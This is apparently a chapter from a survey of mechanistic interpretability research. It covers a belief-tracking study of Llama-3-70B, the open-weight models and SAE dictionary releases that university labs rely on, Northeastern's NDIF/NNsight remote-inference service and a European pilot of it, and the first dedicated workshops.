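Some university groups have moved to much larger models. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta roughly 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. The paper, which the Northeastern group wrote with Belinkov and Geiger, combines activation patching, causal abstraction and the search method from the 2023 workshop paper.

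The researchers wrote simple stories from a template. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. Each patching experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly.

Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. For example, Carla, the cup and the coffee all carry the label "second". To answer a question about Carla and the cup, the model first finds the order label of the matching drink, then uses that label to fetch the word. The researchers call each step a lookback. The model keeps two copies of a label, one beside the information and one where the information will be needed. An attention head matches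 the copies and moves the information to where it is needed.

The hypothesis predicts that copying activations between two stories can make the model give an answer that is wrong for both. This can be tested with a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob comes second. The model is asked about Carla's cup in both stories, so the right answers are "coffee" and "tea". The activations at the last token are then copied from the second story into the first. If they already contain the answer, the model should output "tea". If they contain only the label "first", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer".

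The model seems to hold a label until about layer 52 and replace it with the word itself over the next few layers. When the researchers copied activations from any layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". When they copied them from layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Other experiments located the earlier steps, in which the labels of characters and objects are stored at their own words in layers 20 to 34 and reach the words for the drinks in layers 33 to 38.

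Another set of stories said explicitly that one character could watch the other. The researchers took activations from a story where the character could see and copied them into one where the character couldn't, trying to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying the activations for the sentence about who could see whom worked only in layers 10 to 23. Copying those for the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, copying either set alone failed, but copying both worked. We would expect this if the model keeps matching labels in the two places and the two must agree.

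The "beer" result is persuasive because few rival explanations would predict it. The researchers also found the mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which they studied through NDIF. They tested it on a separate set of stories as well.

The claim about beliefs is weaker than the claim about labels. When neither character can see the other, the model only has to remember which drink goes with which person and container. Stories in which one character watches the other come closer to testing real belief tracking, but with two characters the researchers couldn't determine exactly what information the model retrieves. And because they used only stories that the model got right, the experiments don't explain its mistakes. Like the indirect object task, the study uses short template sentences and a one-word answer chosen from a few candidates,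 though the model is far larger.

### Shared papers and changing jobs

These groups overlap heavily. Belinkov co-wrote both ROME and the belief-tracking paper with Bau. Bau sat on the doctoral committees of Barez and of students at Harvard, Oxford and Brown. Andrew Lee was at the University of Michigan when he co-wrote the 2023 correction with Wattenberg, and had moved to Harvard by the 2026 paper.

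Systematic data on who moves between universities and companies are scarce. Bau's CV lists where three former postdoctoral researchers went. Mueller became a professor, Samuel Marks went to Anthropic, and Chris Wendler went to the start-up WorldLabs. Three people are far too few to estimate how often researchers leave for companies, and the CV doesn't list destinations for doctoral students. Nanda went from independent researcher to leading a team at Google DeepMind.

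Researchers also move from industry to universities, as Bau did after two decades, and some hold posts in both. Wattenberg is a part-time member of a Google DeepMind team, and a profile by the privacy association IAPP lists Viégas as a principal scientist at Google.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, has 23 authors from ten universities in six countries, plus two research organisations and one independent researcher. Almost half were at just two universities, with seven at the Technion and four at Northeastern, while the other eight universities had one author each. This concentration matters because, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, building a benchmark means taking a position on which problems deserve the field's attention.

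The MIB author list includes nobody from Harvard, Tel Aviv, Oxford, any Chinese university or any company team, and its one MIT author is not Tegmark. But the 2025 paper on open problems by Sharkey and colleagues includes Wattenberg, Tegmark and Geva, along with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An author list shows only who joined one project and where they worked at the time. Sarah Wiegreffe, for example, is listed in MIB under the nonprofit Ai2 but has since become a professor at the University of Maryland.

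## The company-released models and tools that university work relies on, 2019 to 2026

The Harvard researchers could train Othello-GPT themselves because it is small. Few universities can train a language model that writes fluent English. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 8B, one of its smaller models, took 1.46 million hours on high-end chips (GPUs). At a rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost over $4 million.

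Companies sell access to their best models through programming interfaces that mostly just accept and return text. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that these interfaces hide the activations, which rules out probes, SAEs and patching. The interfaces also hide gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal number changed slightly. Researchers use gradients to estimate the results of many patching experiments at once. Anthropic built an internal system, Garçon, that lets its researchers inspect and alter large models.

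University researchers therefore mostly use open-weight models, and depend on whoever chooses to release them. Size is still an obstacle. A laboratory with top-end GPUs can study a model with 70 billion weights, but one with 530 billion needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines. (Northeastern's NDIF service exists to get around this problem.)

### From GPT-2 to Qwen

| Family | Who released it | Number of weights | Terms | Training text |
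|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Modified MIT licence, which allows almost any use | Not released |
| Pythia (2023) | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | 14 million to 12 billion | Apache 2.0, also permissive | Released |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Meta | 1 billion to 405 billion | Meta's own licence | Not released |
| Gemma 2 and 3 (2024–2025) | Google | 270 million to 27 billion | Google's own licence | Not released |
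| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | Alibaba | 0.5 billion to 72 billion | Apache 2.0 for most sizes | Not released |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it was worried about misuse. The smallest version runs on a laptop. Wang and colleagues published a circuit for it, which gave later researchers a result to compare theirs with.

EleutherAI designed the Pythia models for research. It trained models of different sizes on the same text in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights at different stages of training) for each. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used checkpoints of Pythia-1B to study how the model learns about language. The researchers trained a dictionary of features shared between two or three checkpoints to see which features appeared, persisted or faded. Each run took 6 to 12 hours on one GPU. Nobody outside Meta or Google could do this with Llama or Gemma,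 because neither company publishes such checkpoints.

When Meta released Llama in February 2023, it gave the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online within days. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can use the later versions, though the licence forbids some uses and requires the largest technology companies to ask permission. Google places similar restrictions on the use of Gemma 2 and 3. Alibaba's terms for Qwen 2.5 are stricter for the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter models than for the other sizes.

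### Ready-made dictionaries of features

A researcher who wants to study a model's features must also train SAEs, often one for each layer. Google DeepMind trained them for its own Gemma 2 models and released them for free. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. Training them took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

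Training the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders (SAEs) took about 20 pebibytes of disk space, or over 22,000 one-terabyte drives. For each token, the model produces several thousand numbers, called activations, at every location, and most of the SAEs needed eight billion tokens. The activations from one location in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model filled about 100 tebibytes. The team stored them because regenerating them for each new SAE would have cost much more. Anyone may reuse the SAEs if they credit the source, although Gemma 2 has a more restrictive licence.

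Xipeng Qiu's group at Fudan University released a comparable set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B two months later. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 SAEs, two sizes at each of four locations in all 32 layers. The group trained them on public text, so other researchers can repeat the training, which they can't do for Gemma Scope because Google kept its training text private. The group hoped a shared set would give researchers a "common language" and spare them from training the same SAEs repeatedly.

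Reuse only works if a dictionary is still accurate outside its training conditions. He and colleagues had trained theirs on passages of up to 1,024 tokens. On documents eight times as long, the error in reconstructing activations rose by only 12% near the end. The SAEs also worked on the chat version of the model, except at the last layer. But when the team inspected a sample of features by hand, about 10% had no pattern that they could recognise. (How useful SAE features are in practice is a separate question, which later benchmarks tried to measure.)

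A quarter of the Fudan dictionaries are transcoders. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, but a transcoder uses sparse features to predict a block's output from its input. This helps researchers find circuits because they can follow the calculation through the block.

In May 2025 Anthropic released code that uses transcoders to draw attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt, and how strongly each contributed to later features and to the answer. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme led the code's development, according to the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). One was Michael Hanna, the circuit researcher from Amsterdam. Neuronpedia, a website run by the research organisation Decode Research, lets people create and explore the graphs without writing code.

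Anthropic demonstrated the code on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B rather than on its own Claude models. A student who traces a circuit in Gemma this way uses Anthropic's method and Google's model and transcoders. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint review of the method by five organizations that are not universities: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and the start-up Goodfire.

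Gemma Scope 2 followed in late 2025 and covers every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models (five sizes, each in a base and a chat version). Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team had "deprioritized" fundamental research on tools like SAEs, though it hoped others would find them useful. ARENA, a widely used interpretability course, planned to switch its exercises to the new set. A company can therefore shape what students learn with a tool that its own researchers have partly moved on from. Other companies are still producing such sets. Neuronpedia lists Qwen Scope, which Alibaba released in May 2026 for models including the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5.

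### What a laboratory saves

The cost of training a dictionary depends on how much of the model it covers. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), most of the transcoders for a single layer took about three hours each on one H200, a high-end Nvidia GPU. Five sets covering all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours in total, or $420 at $3 an hour. Most laboratories could afford that, but the runs for just one layer, including the search for good settings, took about 300 hours. A laboratory that downloads a finished set avoids both the search and the final training run.

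Larger models need much more hardware. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B on 32 H200s, using ten billion tokens of text. Cross-layer transcoders take even more computation, because each feature can contribute to the output of several later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that training them for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and considers the largest models out of reach. Even Google released cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models.

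Training Gemma Scope took a fraction of the computing used to train GPT-3, which would come to roughly 40,000 hours on a modern GPU, or $120,000 at $3 an hour, not counting storage. A well-funded group could pay that once, but it would not make sense for hundreds of laboratories to each pay it.

### How far the studied models lag behind

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the gap between the models that researchers study and the best ones available. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research. They removed surveys, tutorials and other works without experiments, anything published before 2019, and studies that used only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, leaving 184 papers.

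For each paper, they looked up the largest studied model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. They averaged the scores when two public leaderboards disagreed. If a model had no score, as with most relatives of BERT (an older Google model that fills in missing words), they estimated one from models of similar size.

Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more. The median open-weight model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 that ratio had grown to 10.3.

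Counting only the largest model in each paper probably makes the field look more up to date than it was, but the papers came from a single review's reference list, which may favour well-known older work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues were presenting NDIF as a remedy for the gap, so they had an interest in finding one. A model with a low score can still suit some questions. Induction heads, for example, appear in very small models.

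*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) provides a newer count for one branch of the field, reviewing studies up to July 2025 of how language models handle syntax. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT together accounted for 62%. The review pools all years, and interest in the subject peaked in 2022, so these figures describe the past better than current practice. The review also didn't rank models by ability, so it can't show whether the gap found in 2024 has narrowed.

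Researchers now use better small models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of why language models miscount the letters in words, covers six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, each in a base and a chat version. All ran on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. The largest has nine billion weights and all six date from 2024, yet every one scores above 40% on MMLU. If someone repeated the 2024 count with the same threshold, the field could appear to have caught up simply because small models had improved.

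### Risks of depending on other people's models

Companies choose model designs for their own reasons, and these choices can affect what researchers find. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit in six models. In the older design, each attention head computes its own keys and values, the numbers it uses to find and copy information from earlier tokens. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values, so the model takes less memory to run. Circuits in the grouped models were concentrated in one or two heads and stopped working when the researchers disabled those heads. In models of similar size with the older design, the circuits were spread across more heads and were harder to disrupt.

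GPT-2 and Pythia use the older multi-head attention, while Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 use grouped-query attention. Researchers who switch to newer models may therefore find neater circuits partly because companies wanted to cut running costs. Six models are too few to support a confident conclusion, since they also differ in other ways.

Hidden training data is another problem. A researcher who finds the parts of Meta's Llama that recall a fact can't check how often the training data stated that fact or whether it included the test sentence.

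A company can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, but it can withdraw a hosted service. In November 2025, Google removed Gemma from its AI Studio website after a US senator complained that it had generated a false accusation against her, though the weights stayed available. Training text can also become unavailable. In 2023, a host took down Books3, a collection of pirated books in the text used to train Pythia, after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

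Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE or transcoder may not use the same mechanisms as the model it imitates, even if their outputs are similar. Failing to find a feature for deception in such a dictionary does not show that the model has none. If many laboratories use the same ready-made dictionary, they may all miss the same features.

### Whether findings carry over

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research had covered three families of models: image networks, BERT-style models and GPT-style models. They considered it an open question how far the findings apply to other models.

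Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares generalizing from the available language models to psychology's long practice of drawing conclusions about people in general from English speakers in rich Western countries. Nobody has defined a representative sample of language models. Trott also argues that "the same circuit" can mean that two models have heads that do the same job, that these heads develop at the same point in training, or that they are in the same place in both models.

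To test this, Trott measured how strongly attention heads in Pythia attend to the previous token. He used four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and nine versions of each that started from different random weights. In all four sizes, specialised heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their positions varied much more than their timing. A claim about when such heads develop may therefore carry over to another model better than a claim about which layer they are in. This was an easy test, because the models were small and shared the same training text. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, without patching to check what they do.

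*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites earlier findings that similar algorithms recur in models of different sizes, though different components carry them out. The researchers used circuit information from one model to predict the circuit in another. If this method proves reliable, a laboratory could study a small model to learn where to look in a large one.

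Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes this harder. Each layer contains from eight to several hundred small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues explain that patching an activation can change which experts the router chooses later. The experimenter then can't easily tell whether the answer changed because of the patched information or because different experts processed it.

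The main argument for staying with a few small models is that results can be compared across studies. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of how models choose between a fact learned in training and a false statement in the prompt. The original code was scattered and many scripts needed substantial changes, but the new team could use the same GPT-2 and Pythia models before trying Llama 3.1 8B. If each laboratory had trained its own model, nobody could have told whether a different result came from the method or the model. This is a good reason to start with a shared model, but there is an equally strong case for also testing a newer one.

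### Fully open models and public money

A fully open model comes with its training text and code as well as its weights. EleutherAI's Pythia was an early example, though EleutherAI relied on a company, Stability AI, for computing power. In 2022, an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer.

Since February 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has released its OLMo models with their training text, code and checkpoints. Its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in a model's output that match the training text word for word, so a researcher can see where the model may be reciting. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to an Ai2 project to build open models for science, and Nvidia promised support worth another $77 million.

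Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre used public money to build Apertus, a language model they released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on the publicly funded Alps supercomputer, using text in more than 1,000 languages, and published the code, checkpoints and instructions for rebuilding the training data under permissive terms.

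The training text of OLMo and Apertus is public, and the models are close in size to those that university groups already study. But Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen Scope don't cover them, so a laboratory that chooses either one may have to train its own sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This gives laboratories a practical reason to keep using the companies' models.

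## A public service for studying large models, 2024 to 2026

A laboratory can do little with a large model it can't run, even if the model is fully open. In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs very large models for researchers across the country. "Inference" means running a trained model.

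Bau leads the project with four Northeastern colleagues. Their team writes the software, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign supplies the computing. In its announcement, NSF named DeltaAI, a new cluster that NCSA had not yet launched. The Public Interest Technology University Network, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges, helps find and train users. NSF hoped these users would include people in medicine, neuroscience, the social sciences and the humanities as well as computer scientists.

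In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, Bau compared the service to an MRI scanner that can read every neuron at every moment. Unlike a scanner, the service also lets researchers change the activity they observe. *NDIF* (2026), an abstract for neuroscientists, likens this to lesion studies, in which researchers damage part of a brain to learn what it does.

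Researchers write their experiments in a software library called NNsight. Before the award, its developers had presented it on a forum for users of PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks. They later posted in the same thread, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, to report the award and say that they would be hiring.

### How an experiment reaches the model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented the design at ICLR in 2025. In one of their examples, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and wants to see which word the model predicts next after setting three neurons in layer 16 to the value 10 at the last token. The three are numbers 394, 5490 and 8929 of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

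In plain PyTorch, the researcher would load the whole model, write a function that changes the neurons, attach it to the right layer, run the model and detach the function. In NNsight, the experiment itself takes three lines. One specifies the prompt and remote execution, one sets the neurons to 10, and one marks the model's output for saving.

The researcher's laptop never needs the model's weights. NNsight downloads only a description of the model's structure, including the size of each part. In the 2025 design, NNsight recorded the three lines of code as an intervention graph, a list of operations and the links between them, instead of applying them immediately.

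A model's own computation is already a graph, in which operations take in values and produce new ones. Call the model's values *V* and its operations *A*, and call the values and operations in the researcher's code *V*′ and *A*′. Two kinds of link join the graphs:

- A getter carries a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations. The getters are a set *G* ⊆ *V* × *A*′.
- A setter carries a value from the researcher's code back to one of the model's operations. The setters are a set *S* ⊆ *V*′ × *A*.

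In the example, a getter fetches the neurons' activations, the researcher's operation overwrites three of them with 10, and a setter passes the edited activations to the model's next step. Another getter fetches the final output. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10, which has already run.

NNsight then converted the graph to text and sent it to a server that already had the model in memory. The server ran the prompt up to layer 16, applied the edit, and ran the remaining layers on the edited activations. It deleted each intermediate value after its last use and returned only the values the researcher had marked for saving. With the three neurons set to 10, the model predicted "lie" instead of "truth".

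This example demonstrates the code rather than a finding about the neurons, because Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show only one prompt and don't check whether three randomly chosen neurons would have a similar effect.

The same code works when a model is too large for one GPU. If the edit involves a layer whose values are split across several GPUs, the server gathers the values, applies the edit, and distributes them again. A researcher can therefore debug an experiment on a small model at home before running it on a large one.

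Saving as little as possible is important because activations are large. Saving the residual stream after each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, for a thousand passages of 100 tokens, would produce about 131 gigabytes, which would take over half an hour to download at 60 megabytes a second. In a patching experiment, the researcher may only want the logit difference, which the server can calculate and return as one number per passage.

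### What replaced the intervention graph

Current versions of NNsight run the researcher's code as ordinary Python instead of recording a graph in this way. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide* explains that the library copies the researcher's lines, compiles them, and runs them in a separate thread (a sequence of instructions that can pause while another runs). When the code accesses a layer's output, its thread waits until the model reaches that layer, then receives the actual numbers and continues. The change seems to have come with version 0.5, in 2025. The project page for version 0.8.4, NDIF's *nnsight* (2026), still describes this approach.

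The main benefit is that researchers can now write code that depends on the model's activations, such as an ordinary "if" statement that edits a layer only when an activation is above some threshold. This did not work in the older design because NNsight recorded the code before the activation existed. One disadvantage is that the code must normally access values in the order the model computes them. If it tries to access layer 5 and then layer 2, it gets stuck, because layer 2 has already finished.

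The three-neuron example looks almost the same in the new version of NNsight, and the same setting still sends it to NDIF. But the new version runs real Python, which removes one of the arguments for the original design. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had contrasted NNsight with Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, which runs any code a researcher writes. They considered it unsafe for several people to share a model that way, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. A shared NNsight server now needs some other way to restrict what users' code can do.

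### Sharing one loaded model

Many people can use one copy of a model because each experiment changes only a single run. If one researcher sets three neurons to 10, the stored weights don't change, so the next researcher still gets the original model. Most experiments also take seconds or less, so the server can run them one after another. NDIF lets the companies that release the models decide who may use them. To use a restricted model such as Llama, a researcher must first accept its terms on Hugging Face, the website that distributes it.

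On an ordinary university cluster, by contrast, each researcher reserves whole machines and loads a separate copy of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two approaches by running activation patching on 32 sentences from the indirect object task. The table gives the average times in seconds.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, cluster | Llama 3.1 8B, NDIF | Llama 3.1 70B, cluster | Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF |
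|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model ready | 5.99 | 0.52 | 43.62 | 0.70 |
| Patching | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

The patching itself was slower through NDIF, because the request and the results had to cross a network. NDIF was faster overall only because the model was already in memory. A researcher on the cluster has to load the model only once, so on these figures the cluster would overtake NDIF at the ninth batch for the smaller model and at the 114th for the larger one.

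Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also timed the OPT models, an older family from Meta, and concluded that NDIF saves time for models with three billion weights or more. That holds only if loading time is included; without it, the cluster was faster at every size, from 125 million weights to 66 billion. For most laboratories, though, access matters much more than a few seconds. The cluster machine in the Llama tests had four H100 GPUs, which would cost $12 an hour at the rate of $3 per GPU used earlier.

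A job on a busy university cluster can wait for hours, while NDIF slows down as more people use it. To measure this slowdown, NDIF's developers simulated 1 to 100 users simultaneously requesting a layer's output from Llama 3.1 8B running on a single GPU. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and individual waits became less predictable. The server processed one request at a time. The developers planned to combine requests from several users into one run of the model, and the software already lets a single user combine several prompts that way. Requests still queue, and NDIF's *Releases* (2026) describes a display that shows users whether their request is waiting, running or complete.

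Petals, an earlier project, instead spreads a large model across volunteers' computers. Each computer runs a few layers and passes the activations to the next. Petals can't run a researcher's edits on those computers. To patch layer 16, the researcher has to download the activations at that point, change them, and upload them before the model can continue.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals by running both on the same GPU and connecting to it over a network. Both took about the same time to run a model without edits, but NDIF was much faster at patching because the activations stayed on the server. The test probably favored Petals, since a real network of volunteers would also have to pass activations between many computers.

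### What NDIF offers in 2026

In mid-2026 NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed the service's 32 GPUs, with eight H200s in one machine and 24 older A40s in six others. The H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. They can hold either Llama 3.1 405B, which takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, but not both at once.

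This probably explains why the home page divided its models into "hot" and "warm". Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were hot, presumably meaning ready for immediate use. The two largest models were warm, so users may have had to wait for the server to load them. NDIF's beta site, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also lists a 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI and an image generator, and offers to load other models and training checkpoints on request.

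Academic users pay nothing, but they need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone in the world can use the NNsight software on their own hardware. People who don't program can run some experiments in a web application called Workbench.

According to the project's home page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, and its Discord server has over 1,200 members. Neither figure measures how many people use the public computers, because the paper count includes any paper that used NNsight on a laboratory's own GPU, and people can join the server without running an experiment. The service has clearly made a difference in some cases. For example, the Northeastern group that studied how models track characters' beliefs used it to test its findings on Llama 3.1 405B. But that group had built the service, so its use is little evidence of demand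 elsewhere. A better measure would be the number of outside groups that ran models they couldn't have run on their own computers.

The choice of models is another limit. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so both are old by the standards of late 2026. The service also can't host closed models such as Claude or GPT. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could, and should, offer similar access to their own models while keeping the weights secret. A company would still have to restrict what users could save, because a user with enough inputs and outputs from one of a model's linear steps could calculate that step's weights.

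NSF's award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF pays in instalments, committing $1.6 million at the start and raising the total to $6.2 million by August 2025, when HigherGov last updated the record. The record lists no renewal. Because the code is open source, another institution could take over if the funding stopped, but it would have to find the GPUs and the staff to maintain them.

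Interpretability researchers in the US can also apply for public computing time through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which serves every field that uses AI. NSF leads NAIRR with 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors, and the program has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024. The five projects in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) include identifying crop pests and planning treatment for cervical cancer. The only one about the internals of language models is NDIF, which itself uses NAIRR resources. A team that gets NAIRR time on a cluster must still set up its own model, which NDIF was meant to make unnecessary.

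### The European pilot

Most European researchers can't use NDIF's computers unless they have an American collaborator. In 2025 a group in a master's programme at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences, in Germany, tested whether a small institution could run its own version (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *eDIF*). They installed the NDIF software on a server with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs, with advice from the Northeastern team. From 29 applications, they chose 16 researchers in seven European countries and gave them free access during a pilot from 12 May to 25 June.

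Three models filled the server's eight GPUs. A version of Llama with 70 billion weights needed five, another with eight billion needed two, and GPT-2 small took the last. DeepSeek had trained both Llama models to imitate R1. GPT-2 small needs only about half a gigabyte of memory, but the software couldn't put two models on the same GPU, so the rest of that GPU's memory went unused.

Use grew from a few requests in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. The server completed most requests, though some runs froze or stopped partway. Splitting a model across several GPUs occasionally caused crashes. Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations.

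Users rated the service 4.2 out of 5 on average for ease of use. About half estimated that it had saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30% to 50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, and these proportions would fit a group of only six. Those who found the service useful may also have been the most likely to reply.

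The participants' choice of models is more informative than the ratings. The pilot was meant to make large models accessible, but participants mostly used GPT-2 and the eight-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the largest one. Users asked for larger models, and also for compact ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3.

The pattern suggests that a lack of hardware isn't the only thing keeping researchers on small models. But six weeks is a short time, and researchers may sensibly have been getting their experiments working on a small model first. The survey of 184 papers by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues couldn't separate hardware from other causes, such as habit, which a free server would not remove.

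The Ansbach team also tried to run the software on a public research cluster at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, which had much larger GPUs made by AMD. Most of the code needed only minor changes to run on AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's. The cluster's rules caused more trouble. Jobs there have a fixed time limit, but a shared service has to run continuously. The security policy also ruled out Docker, the program NDIF uses to package and run its components, so the team had to rewrite much of the setup. The team got the core of the service running, but not a full version. Europe's big public supercomputers, such as LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, are likewise set up for general scientific computing rather than for quick, interactive experiments on a model that stays in memory.

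After the pilot, the participating institutions agreed to keep the Ansbach server open to selected users. They were negotiating for access to a cluster of H200s at Heilbronn University and had applied for a grant to build tools that don't require programming.

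## Dedicated workshops and conference papers, 2024 to 2026

The first academic workshop devoted to mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Shared models and servers had already made experiments easier to run, and the workshop gave researchers a place to present the results.

Five of the seven organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) came from universities: Barez from Oxford, Geva from Tel Aviv, Tegmark from MIT, and Chan and another doctoral student from Berkeley. The others were Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, and Geiger of Pr(Ai)²R. In the call for papers, the organisers wrote that companies and universities were working in fairly separate threads, each with its own notation and terminology, and that they wanted to bring the two together. Anyone who had registered for ICML's workshops could attend, whereas the community's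 earlier workshops had been invitation-only.

### What the first workshop's rules encouraged

The organisers accepted 93 of the 143 papers submitted, or 65%. Main conferences are much more selective. ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025 and 27% in 2026, according to its fact sheet (2026).

Papers had a limit of either four or eight pages. Four pages is enough to report one experiment, about as much as a researcher might otherwise have put in a forum post. Authors could add appendices of any length, but reviewers didn't have to read them, so the main argument had to fit within the page limit. Authors heard back 25 days after the deadline, compared with about three months for ICML's main conference in 2026.

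Review was double-blind, which was meant to keep an author's employer or forum reputation from influencing reviewers. OpenReview, the website that handled submissions, could take two weeks to approve accounts for people without an institutional email address, such as independent researchers, and the organisers warned them to sign up early.

The workshop was non-archival, so students could get comments without giving up later publication, and authors could submit papers that were also under review elsewhere. The organisers did exclude papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted, which kept the poster sessions for new work. (They had dropped this restriction by 2026, when the workshop also took papers from ICML's main conference.)

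The organisers also invited rigorous negative results, software, datasets, coding tutorials, clear explanations of poorly explained ideas, and position papers. Researchers depend on such work but often get little credit for it. In a forum exchange, *Would a tooling paper be appropriate for this workshop?*, one commenter thought a paper about a software tool would fit well, and advised including examples of things that used to be hard and were now easy, so that readers would want to use the tool.

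This invitation conflicted somewhat with the review criteria of originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance, because a careful report that a known method fails may be strong and relevant without being very original. Still, three of the five prizewinning papers examined the field's own methods. One developed statistical tests for proposed circuits, one used models trained on board games to measure the quality of SAEs, and one described problems with explanations based on counterfactuals (what would have happened if some part had been different). The top two prizes went to a study of how language models arrange related concepts and a paper on a new method for reading information from activations.

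### The second edition

The workshop did not run at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, in December 2024. Nanda instead spoke about the evidence for SAEs at a broader workshop there on interpretable AI (Nanda 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders*, abstract).

The second edition took place at NeurIPS in San Diego on 7 December 2025. It received 320 submissions, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended. The limit for long papers rose to nine pages. In an August update, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed papers still under review for NeurIPS itself, so researchers could present their work at the workshop even if the conference rejected it.

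The organisers accepted anything that improves "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". This is close to what Saphra and Wiegreffe call the broad technical sense of "mechanistic", which doesn't require a causal claim. The blog post *NeurIPS 2025* (2025) describes three papers that one attendee presented. Two were about superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The third was a benchmark for methods that generate fluent text to activate a chosen feature.

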